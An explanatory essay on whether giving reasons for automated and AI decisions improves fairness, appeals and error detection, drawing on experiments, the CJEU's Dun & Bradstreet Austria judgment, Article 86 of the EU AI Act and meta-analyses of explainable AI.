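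Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested four kinds of reason on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who had applied for a master's course, and then saw the authority's letter. Some letters gave only the decision, while others added one kind of reason. Half the participants learned that a human had decided and half that the process was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none.

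| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this applicant failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons specific to the individual case raised fairness ratings the most, and they raised them more for automated decisions than for human ones. Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones. When the letter gave the reasons the applicant had failed, the gap shrank to 0.17 points.

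Participants' ratings of the decision's fairness and of how fairly the applicant was treated were very closely correlated (0.88). This is a problem for the argument from disagreement, which depends on people being able to think that a decision was wrong but that the court treated them fairly. Participants may have hardly distinguished between the two, or the reasons may have persuaded them that the decision was right. A mother who learns that every daycare centre she chose is full, for example, has less reason to disagree with the decision, so her trust in the court has not been tested by disagreement.

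A German experiment with 929 people found no benefit from explanations. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had participants enter their preferences into what they were told was an AI system for sharing out work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Before learning the result, some saw no explanation, some a short account of the factors the system had weighed, and some a long technical one with a diagram of a neural network. Each person then got what they wanted in two of the four scenarios and something else in the other two.

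Getting what they wanted was the strongest predictor of whether participants trusted the AI, thought it fair and would use it again. The analysis gave strong evidence that the explanations had no overall effect on any of these, and that they did not help people who had lost out. The explanations described how the system worked but not why anyone had missed out, which Esch, Werner and colleagues regard as a key limitation. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue more generally, in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that people affected by a decision need to know a system's purpose and rationale as well as how it works. However, the missing reasons cannot fully explain why the explanations had no effect, because in Dublin an explanation of how the AI worked did raise trust.

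The stakes and the timing may also have mattered. Most people care less about a garden plot than about a court case, and an explanation probably means more to someone who has just lost than to someone still waiting for a decision. The two studies also compared different things. Everyone in the Dublin study lost, so it could not show how much an explanation matters compared with the result. Losing may well have reduced trust in the court far more than the explanation restored it.

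Esch, Fares and colleagues studied real but minor decisions. At a German university, 329 students on 39 courses received topics for presentations or projects. Their lecturers told some of them that an AI had allocated the topics and others that a person had, and told about half that the process was fair. Neither statement affected how fair the students found the process or how much they trusted it. Students who liked their topics rated the process higher. The researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, so this link is weaker evidence than the one in the study of 929 people, but these students had to work on the topics they received. Telling students that a process is fair is also very different from giving them a reason for the decision.

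Chen and colleagues asked Americans about AI judges in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. People thought human judges were fairer. The gap narrowed, and in some comparisons may have disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. A hearing before a machine raised the fairness ratings, which is surprising if the point of a hearing is for another human to listen.

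Doubts about whether the machine was accurate and thorough explained more of the gap than doubts about whether it understood the litigant or gave them a voice, which differs from what the Dublin result might suggest. Chen and colleagues conclude that good evidence of accuracy could eventually narrow the gap. The two results are compatible, since an explanation may make people feel respected even if their main doubt about a machine is its accuracy. But if accuracy is the main worry, a published error rate might reassure people as much as a personal explanation would, and they could check it.

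### Reasons with nothing in them

None of these experiments varied whether the decision was right. Esch, Werner and colleagues varied whether it was favourable, but an unfavourable decision can be right. The other experiments varied who made the decision, what they explained or how they ran the process. A rise in trust could therefore mean that people understood the reasons and found them good, or that any reason would have raised their trust.

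In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that a reason may persuade people even when it tells them nothing new. An experimenter asked people waiting at a photocopier to let her copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94 per cent did. When she said only that she had to make copies, 93 per cent agreed. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test on 30 people with a program that recommended meals. Uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, though 30 people divided among three groups is too few to rule out a fair-sized difference.

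The letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment that referred only to the applicable regulations were designed to test the same idea. A public authority always has to follow the applicable regulations, so the sentence told the applicant nothing. It still raised perceived fairness, by nearly half as much as a full individual reason when a human had decided and by about a quarter as much when a machine had. For university admissions decided by a person, it raised perceived fairness as much as the full reason did. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that people backed models they had good cause to reject.

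The content of a reason still matters to people. In the automated cases, a full reason had four times the effect of an empty one. When Langer's experimenter asked to copy 20 pages instead of five, 24 per cent of people agreed whether they heard an empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed when they heard a real one. People seem to listen more carefully when they have more at stake. Litigants have a great deal at stake, so they may be harder to placate than survey volunteers.

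But people can notice that a reason has content without checking that it is true. In one of Henning and Langenbach's letters, the authority tells the mother that no places are free at the daycare centres she chose. That is a proper reason and specific to her, but if a clerk or a program had misread the waiting list, she would have received the same sentence and presumably found it just as fair.

### Whether fewer appeals are a good sign

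The Dublin researchers present the fall in people's intention to appeal as a benefit, a sign that explanations make rulings seem more legitimate. Sometimes it would be a benefit, because appeals are slow and expensive, and an explanation can stop someone from spending their savings on a hopeless case. But appeals are also how courts correct their mistakes, so the benefit depends on which appeals people drop.

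In an invented example, 100 people lose their cases, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly. If nobody explains the ruling, half of each group appeals, and the appeal court always decides correctly. The table compares explanations that reassure everybody equally with explanations that help people see whether the ruling was sound.

| | No explanation | Reassuring | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rulings appealed, of 80 | 40 | 32 | 24 |
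| Wrong rulings appealed, of 20 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| All appeals | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 10 | 12 | 4 |

Both explanations cut appeals from 50 to 40, so they would get the same score in a survey that asked only whether people intended to appeal, even though the reassuring one leaves three times as many people with a wrong ruling. If the court got half its cases wrong, the informative explanation would increase appeals from 50 to 55, because 40 of the 50 people with wrong rulings would appeal, and so would 15 of the other 50. Fewer appeals are therefore a good sign only if the court was mostly right.

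PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* (2026) describes research by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who gave large language models difficult legal questions and found that the quality of each side's arguments significantly influenced the answers. The questions came from real appeal cases in several countries, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). A party with a better lawyer might therefore win a case that deserved to fail. The explanation would then repeat that lawyer's argument, and the loser would receive a persuasive but wrong ruling. Good advocates influence human judges too, so this does not show that AI would do worse, but it does show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a correct ruling.

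A missed appeal may also do more harm when AI is involved. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that when one of thousands of human officials has a peculiar bias, correcting a single decision on appeal does little for the whole system. If one program helps decide thousands of cases, an appeal that exposes a fault in it could lead to a correction in all of them. That appeal will probably come from someone whom the explanation did not satisfy.

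Courts may be slow to notice when people who should have appealed did not. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found the justice system measures AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. The reassuring explanation and the informative one are equally efficient, since each prevents ten appeals.

An experiment could tell the two apart fairly easily. Participants would read a short case file and then a ruling. Half would get a sound ruling, and half would get one that relies on a fact the file contradicts, like the tenant's missing inventory. Within each half, some participants would get no reasons, some an empty reason and some the real one. If the argument from disagreement is right, the real reasons should support trust in the sound ruling and reduce trust in the flawed one. The method is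 familiar, since experiments on AI advice already vary whether the advice is right.

### Respect as something courts owe

Defenders of explanation can reply that a court owes the loser reasons whether or not giving them helps catch errors. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, describes law as a way of governing that respects people, because it treats them as people who may have something to say about how a rule applies to them. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that courts differ from other ways of settling things because the parties take part by offering proofs and arguments. If the tenant has argued that the floor was already damaged and the court replies only that she must pay £900, it wrongs her by treating her argument as if she had never made it, even if £900 is the correct amount.

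Lawyers writing about AI have taken up the same idea. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, compare several theories of why litigants should be able to challenge a ruling. A challenge can correct errors, and it also has value in itself because it respects the litigant's dignity. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) holds that a ruling's legitimacy depends on a fair process as well as good reasoning, and that being able to appeal to a human judge is an important safeguard.

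The reply seems right about what courts owe. Eric Loomis would have deserved to know why he was going to prison even if his COMPAS score had been perfect. But the duty to respect people is different from a duty to make them feel respected, and the Dublin figure of 61 to 72 per cent concerns how people feel. The letter about applicable regulations made applicants feel more respected but told them nothing. An authority that chose such letters because they reduced complaints would be managing people rather than respecting them. Henning and Langenbach observe that agencies can seem fairer by giving very simple reasons, but they add that the choice of reasons depends "not only, and maybe not even mainly" on how fair people find them.

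If courts explain their rulings out of respect for the losing party, their reasons must be true and must answer what that party argued. Sometimes those reasons will reveal a mistake, and the losing party will trust the court less and appeal, even though the court gave the explanation it owed. Anyone who defends explanations on the grounds of respect therefore cannot treat higher trust or fewer appeals as proof that the explanations are working.

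The duty to explain a ruling is also harder to meet than it looks when a judge has used AI. A judge who agrees with a program's recommendation can always write sensible reasons for it afterwards. The tenant would get a polite, specific answer about the photographs, but it might have nothing to do with why she lost.

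## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

European data protection law gives some people the right to know how a program reached a decision about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court set out what companies must tell these people. The case concerned a woman in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

### What the company told her

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified only as CK. A phone operator refused her a contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had found that she was not creditworthy.

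CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else.

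In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK then took the council to court.

The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had rejected her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court advised that CK needed at least the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert added that the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could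 check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the process is complicated. The Court based its answer on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons.

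On this reasoning, sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union also cited official guidelines under which companies need not disclose the full algorithm. The ruling therefore goes further than the expert's list by requiring someone to make the material understandable, but it may give CK less detail about the algorithm. Eric Loomis, who wanted to know how COMPAS weighed its factors, might not have got the weights under this ruling either.

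The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented example, an applicant needs 60 points and has 54. The table shows what would happen if one fact about her were different.

| Changed fact | Points gained | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at her address instead of one | 8 | 62 | Accepted |
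| A man instead of a woman | 7 | 61 | Accepted |
| A home in the next district | 6 | 60 | Accepted |
| Aged 40 instead of 30 | 3 | 57 | Refused |

The applicant can use this without any mathematics. If she has lived at her address for five years, she has found a mistake. If the company has the right date, she knows she could reapply in two years. The row about sex might give her grounds for a discrimination complaint.

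But a company could send her only the row about her address. That row would be accurate, but she would not learn that being a woman had also contributed to the refusal. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data a company used should prevent this, although the ruling does not specify how many variations a company must describe.

A company can produce a what-if answer by running its real program again with one fact changed, so the answer is correct about what the program would have done even if nobody can follow the calculation. But CK cannot run the program herself and would have to trust the company, whose previous account did not match the decision. The Court said that if the company had prepared a different profile of CK for the phone operator, she could obtain it under her ordinary right to see her personal data, and the company would have to explain why its result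 differed from the one it had sent her.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally barred access that would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

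This is an improvement on the Loomis case, in which the judge who used the score could not see how the program had calculated it. An official who has the formula can notice when a company's explanation does not match it. But the official has to check, and needs the skill to understand the formula. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to decide what to ask for.

The Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw its attention to the judgment and to people's right to information about credit scoring.

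### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But if an employee of the phone company had considered CK's score along with other evidence before refusing her, she might have had no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that, for the same reason, the GDPR right would cover a robot judge but not a human judge who uses AI for advice, which is much more common.

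The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

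| | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | Which data it used, and how they led to the result | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

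Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes programs used to assess a person's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, and some that assist judges. EU and national law can make exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that it is relevant only to people the GDPR right does not cover.

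The duty to explain the system's role could be valuable because a human official might give reasons that sound complete without mentioning that a program recommended the decision. The person affected would then not know there was a program to question.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted in July to amend the Act, delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change or postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August.

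However, the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk. According to a working document from the Council of the European Union, no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies, but Article 86 is among the provisions that "may already apply". Most likely, the right exists but covers no decisions before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

Some people may have to wait much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that. The July amendments make clear that this exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. In 2029, a bank could therefore install a scoring program that its maker first sold in 2027, and applicants might have no right to an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends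 in August 2030.

### What reasons are for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need to be able to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over them. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy". If people know an institution's rules, they can plan their lives to meet them, and if they know how the institution applied those rules to them, they can hold it to account for mistakes and unfair treatment. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who call contesting a decision without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

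What counts as a good explanation depends on what the person could do with it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, quotes Kaminski's point that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors an institution used. CK might have needed her data, the factors or advice about what to change, but she could not know which until she saw some of this.

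On this view, an explanation may succeed even if it lowers trust. Before the company replied, CK knew only that the operator had refused her. Afterwards she had a very good score that contradicted the refusal, which gave her better reason to distrust the company and a stronger case against it. A survey asking whether she felt fairly treated would presumably have counted the explanation as a failure.

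People can also learn from the reasons for a decision that a complaint is hopeless. BEUC cites an earlier judgment in which the Court of Justice said people should be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether it is worth going to court. As with appeals against court rulings, a fall in complaints does not show that the explanations were good.

BEUC wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Article 86 requires only an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an organisation could give both without mentioning that nobody had checked the data. BEUC therefore asks for official guidelines that interpret the article more broadly.

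### Three choices about explanations

Even an organisation that wants to comply has choices to make. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss three of them for AI in courts, and they apply to credit scores too.

An explanation can be general or specific. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts the outcomes of cases for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, gives only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by legal merit, gives reasons for each result. Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer specific explanations, because a litigant wants to know about their own case. General information is still useful for objecting to the system as a whole. If CK learned that the program wrongly rejected one applicant in five, she could argue that nobody should use it, even if she could not show that it was wrong about her.

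An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to how the model works. When nobody can follow a model's workings, developers often approximate them. LIME, for example, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to identify the most important factors. The simple model may describe the original well for applicants similar to CK and badly for others. Different approximations of the same model can also give plausible explanations that contradict each other.

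Metikoš and van Domselaar show that whether an explanation must be faithful depends on the theory behind the right. If explanations exist to catch errors, an unfaithful one is nearly useless, because people will object to factors that hardly affected the decision. If they exist to let people take part in a reasoned discussion, or to show respect, a plausible account might be enough. Metikoš and van Domselaar themselves insist on faithful explanations, since a friendly but false one could leave people feeling respected while the injustice continued. The Court of Justice did not discuss these theories, but its phrase "actually applied" is hard to reconcile with an account that is only plausible.

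One way to get faithful explanations is to use a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends. There is little reason to object if the model is as accurate as one they can't read. If it is less accurate, people who care only about correct results will reject it. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the loss of accuracy can be justified, partly because people are owed a fair procedure and partly because those who understand a decision may correct it.

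The second of these reasons depends on how many people get wrong decisions corrected. Suppose an opaque program gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a readable one gets 890. If nobody can contest the opaque program's decisions, its 100 errors remain. The readable program makes 110 errors, so it does equally well if 10 of those 110 people, or one in eleven, use their explanation to get the decision corrected. If more of them do, the readable program produces more correct results, provided that challenges don't also overturn correct decisions. If hardly anyone objects, fairness is the only reason left to prefer the readable program.

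### Human deciders are opaque too

Many people object that rights like these hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that upbringing or mood may influence a judge's decision without being mentioned in the written judgment. The parties argue about the reasons the judge gives, and nobody demands to examine the judge's brain, even though courts are the most tightly constrained kind of official decision-making. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that demanding an AI system's inner workings would be a double standard, and that explanations which approximate its behaviour are enough.

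They are right that people can contest a decision without tracing its causes. The Court of Justice accepted something similar when it declined to require disclosure of the full algorithm. But the objection supports giving people the kind of reasons a human would have to give, and CK did not get even those. A human official who refused her and said only that all the facts had counted equally would not have given her a reason either.

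Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that plausible reasons may hide a serious fault. A profiling system could single out an ethnic minority while its explanations denied any bias. Human officials can hide prejudice in the same way, but a program may repeat its fault in thousands of cases.

A judge's stated reasons also put pressure on later rulings, even when they are not the whole truth. A judge who says that dated photographs outweigh a tenant's memory will look inconsistent if the next ruling goes the other way on similar evidence. An account that someone writes of a program's decision afterwards does not change how the program decides the next case. But we can rerun a program with a different sex or address, which we cannot do with a judge. It is reasonable to ask more of programs than of judges where such checks are possible.

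### Gaming and disuse

Lenders may worry that applicants who know the rules will game them. How serious this is depends on the rule. An applicant who pays off a debt to raise their score has become a better risk, but one who registers at a cousin's address in a richer district has not. The law makes some allowance for this worry by letting companies withhold the exact formula if a court or authority agrees. Annex III also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, where explanations would most help the people committing it.

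Companies can also game explanations, for example by sending only the row about the address. Metikoš and van Domselaar's demand for faithful explanations does not entirely solve this, because that row faithfully shows part of what the program used. Somebody independent has to compare what the company said with what the program used.

The objection that few people will use the right is harder to answer. Most people are not computer scientists, and neither are their lawyers. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale call it a "transparency fallacy" to expect individuals to find a system's faults from an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that using the right takes money and time, and that governments often use AI on people who have little of either, such as migrants. CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year. She went through a data protection authority and several courts, and the Court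 of Justice ruled more than five years after her first court victory.

Yet CK needed no technical skill to see that a very good score did not fit with a refusal. One persistent person can also help many others, because the ruling applies to credit agencies throughout the EU. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that journalists and campaigning organisations, not only litigants, should guard against faulty AI. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would at least reach people who don't know they have a right to ask. It also wants organisations to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse to explain a decision.

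## Whether explanations help users catch AI errors

CK learned that something was wrong with her credit check only after the phone operator had turned her down, but a doctor who takes advice from an AI model needs to notice a mistake before treating the patient. Regulators have called for explanations partly because a doctor who can see what a model used might also see when it used the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 clinicians.

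### X-ray highlights and a biased model

The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. The researchers used a sound model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the rest. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes one biased model that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people.

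About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw highlights on the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the model that judged patients by their weight, the highlights fell on body fat. In patients over 80, the highlights could fall on low bone density, which University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives as an example of irrelevant information. The table shows how often the clinicians' diagnoses were right.

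| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time, so the sound model helped a little and the biased one did a lot of harm. The highlights recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so even at the favourable end more than a third of the harm would remain.

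There is no sign that the highlights made clinicians more gullible, either. Accuracy was slightly higher with highlights for both models. When clinicians went from the sound model to the biased one, their accuracy fell 14.2 points without highlights and 13.5 points with them.

The highlights probably failed partly because they make no claim a doctor can disagree with. Anyone with medical training could see the danger in the rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. A patch of colour over body fat shows which area influenced a model, but the doctor has to guess why. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that people tend to assume the model relied on whatever they would have thought important. Being overweight raises the risk of heart failure, so a busy doctor could easily mistake that highlight for evidence of sound medical reasoning.

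Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern, and the trial tested only one kind of explanation. But highlights also added little in a study where the model worked well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes this study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

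### Advice based on photographs and specifications

A written explanation can express claims that a patch of colour cannot. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested written explanations on 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars, but not professionally. Each participant looked at 16 advertisements with photographs and technical specifications, and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. They also saw advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice matched the verdict of three independent experts 75 per cent of the time.

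The researchers had also asked the model for two separate judgements, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate judgements | 72% | 36% | 63% |
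| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice, separate judgements and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across both pairs of groups, explanations led participants to accept right advice more often, 74.6 per cent of the time instead of 69.9 per cent. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). For every 100 cars, they accepted 3.5 more right answers and 0.6 more wrong ones when given explanations, so their decisions improved.

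It is less clear that they became better judges of the advice. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice grew from 10 to 12 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. They at least did not get worse at judging it, unlike the hypothetical user who answered 100 questions. But anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

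Mishra and colleagues expected the separate judgements to help as well, especially when they conflicted, because seeing a conflict would make people look harder at the car. Seeing the judgements led participants to accept more of the right advice (74.7 per cent, up from 69.8) but also to override less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent, down from 41.9). Almost all of this change came from cars on which the two judgements agreed. On those cars, participants who could see the agreement overrode 25.0 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who could not. When the judgements conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference.

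The two judgements came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The advice was right equally often whether they agreed or not, but participants had no way of knowing this, since nobody told them which of their decisions were right.

Showing the separate judgements still seemed to raise accuracy slightly, because the advice was usually right. The display adds 4.9 acceptances per 100 pieces of right advice and 6.1 per 100 pieces of wrong advice. If people reacted the same way to a worse system, the display would lower accuracy when that system was right less than about 55 per cent of the time.

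The experiment doesn't show that disagreement is useless as a warning. In many real systems, sources probably do conflict more often when there is an error, and people who received feedback might learn to use those conflicts to spot errors.

### What the pooled studies measured

Several meta-analyses seem to contradict one another if their different comparisons aren't kept separate. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) drew on 27 articles about tasks with a right and a wrong answer. It compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI, with about 4,589 participants. Another comparison, with 7,706 participants, was between AI advice with explanations and AI advice without them, which shows what the explanations add. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer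 and colleagues, 2022) had made the same comparisons with nine articles.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies to answer a different question, whether people trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies collected by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. Their re-analysis compared a person and an AI working together with whichever did better alone, and looked at whether participants had learned the correct answer after each decision.

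| Analysis | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Explained advice and no AI | Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained and unexplained advice | Accuracy | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained and unexplained advice | Accuracy | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Atf and Lewis | More and less explainable AI | Trust | 0.196 (correlation) | 0.174 to 0.218 |
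| Berger and colleagues | Team with explanations and feedback, and the better of person or AI | Performance | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Berger and colleagues | Team with explanations but no feedback, and the better of person or AI | Performance | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Apart from the correlation, these effects are differences in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would move an average performer to about the 70th percentile of people working without AI. An effect of 0.09 would move an average user of unexplained advice only to about the 54th percentile of people given such advice, so most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice rather than the explanation.

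Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag found an effect of 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, for instance because of how researchers assigned participants to groups, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk. Leaving out the high-risk experiments lowered the overall effect to 0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results also vary between settings. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so an organisation that adds explanations to its system can't assume they will help.

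Haag found no reliable difference between kinds of explanation. What-if explanations, which the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK, had an effect of −0.02. This does not show the Court was wrong, because CK wanted to contest a decision, while the participants were trying to make one.

The link with trust is also weak. A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust, which most of the studies measured with questionnaires. The correlation doesn't show that trust was calibrated, because it would also have been stronger if people trusted a faulty system more when it explained itself. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, but they describe 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how those yielded correlations.

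Haag's analysis and the one by Berger and colleagues use different baselines, so the figure of −0.31 for explanations without feedback does not contradict Haag or show that explanations do harm. In the used-car experiment, participants with explanations did better than those without, which counts as a benefit in Haag's analysis. They also did worse than the AI would have done alone, which counts as a loss in the analysis by Berger and colleagues. Explanations may lead people to override good advice less often, but still often enough to do worse than the AI alone.

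Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful. An explanation shows users what the AI relied on, and feedback shows them when that led to a mistake. After enough cases, a clinician might notice that a model was usually wrong when it highlighted body fat. People in the typical study could not learn this way because they made about 30 decisions in one session, without feedback.

The evidence for this is still thin. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, none of them compared groups with and without it, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. The difference between studies with and without feedback is clearer, at 0.60, but those studies may also have differed in other ways. Feedback is also not always available. For example, a judge who seldom finds out whether a ruling was right could not learn from explanations in this way.

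None of these analyses measured calibration directly. Accuracy can rise because people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, and this accounted for much of the rise in the used-car experiment.

### The cost of checking an answer

A user who accepts wrong advice may be making a sensible decision about effort. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, and accepting a wrong answer creates 30 minutes of extra work. Accepting every answer then adds an average of 6 minutes per case. If the user can only check an answer by redoing the task, which takes 10 minutes, not checking saves time.

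An explanation that lets the user find any error in 2 minutes makes checking worthwhile, because checking then takes less time than the user would lose on average by accepting blindly. An explanation that takes 8 minutes to work through is too slow to help. But the same explanation that makes checking quick may also impress the user so much that they come to believe the AI is wrong only once in 20 cases. Accepting blindly then appears to lose them only a minute and a half on average, so they won't take even 2 minutes to check.

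Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer sufficiently easier than doing the task. For example, finding the way through a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued similarly in 2024 that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI could alone only if the explanations let them verify the answer, and that explanations rarely do.

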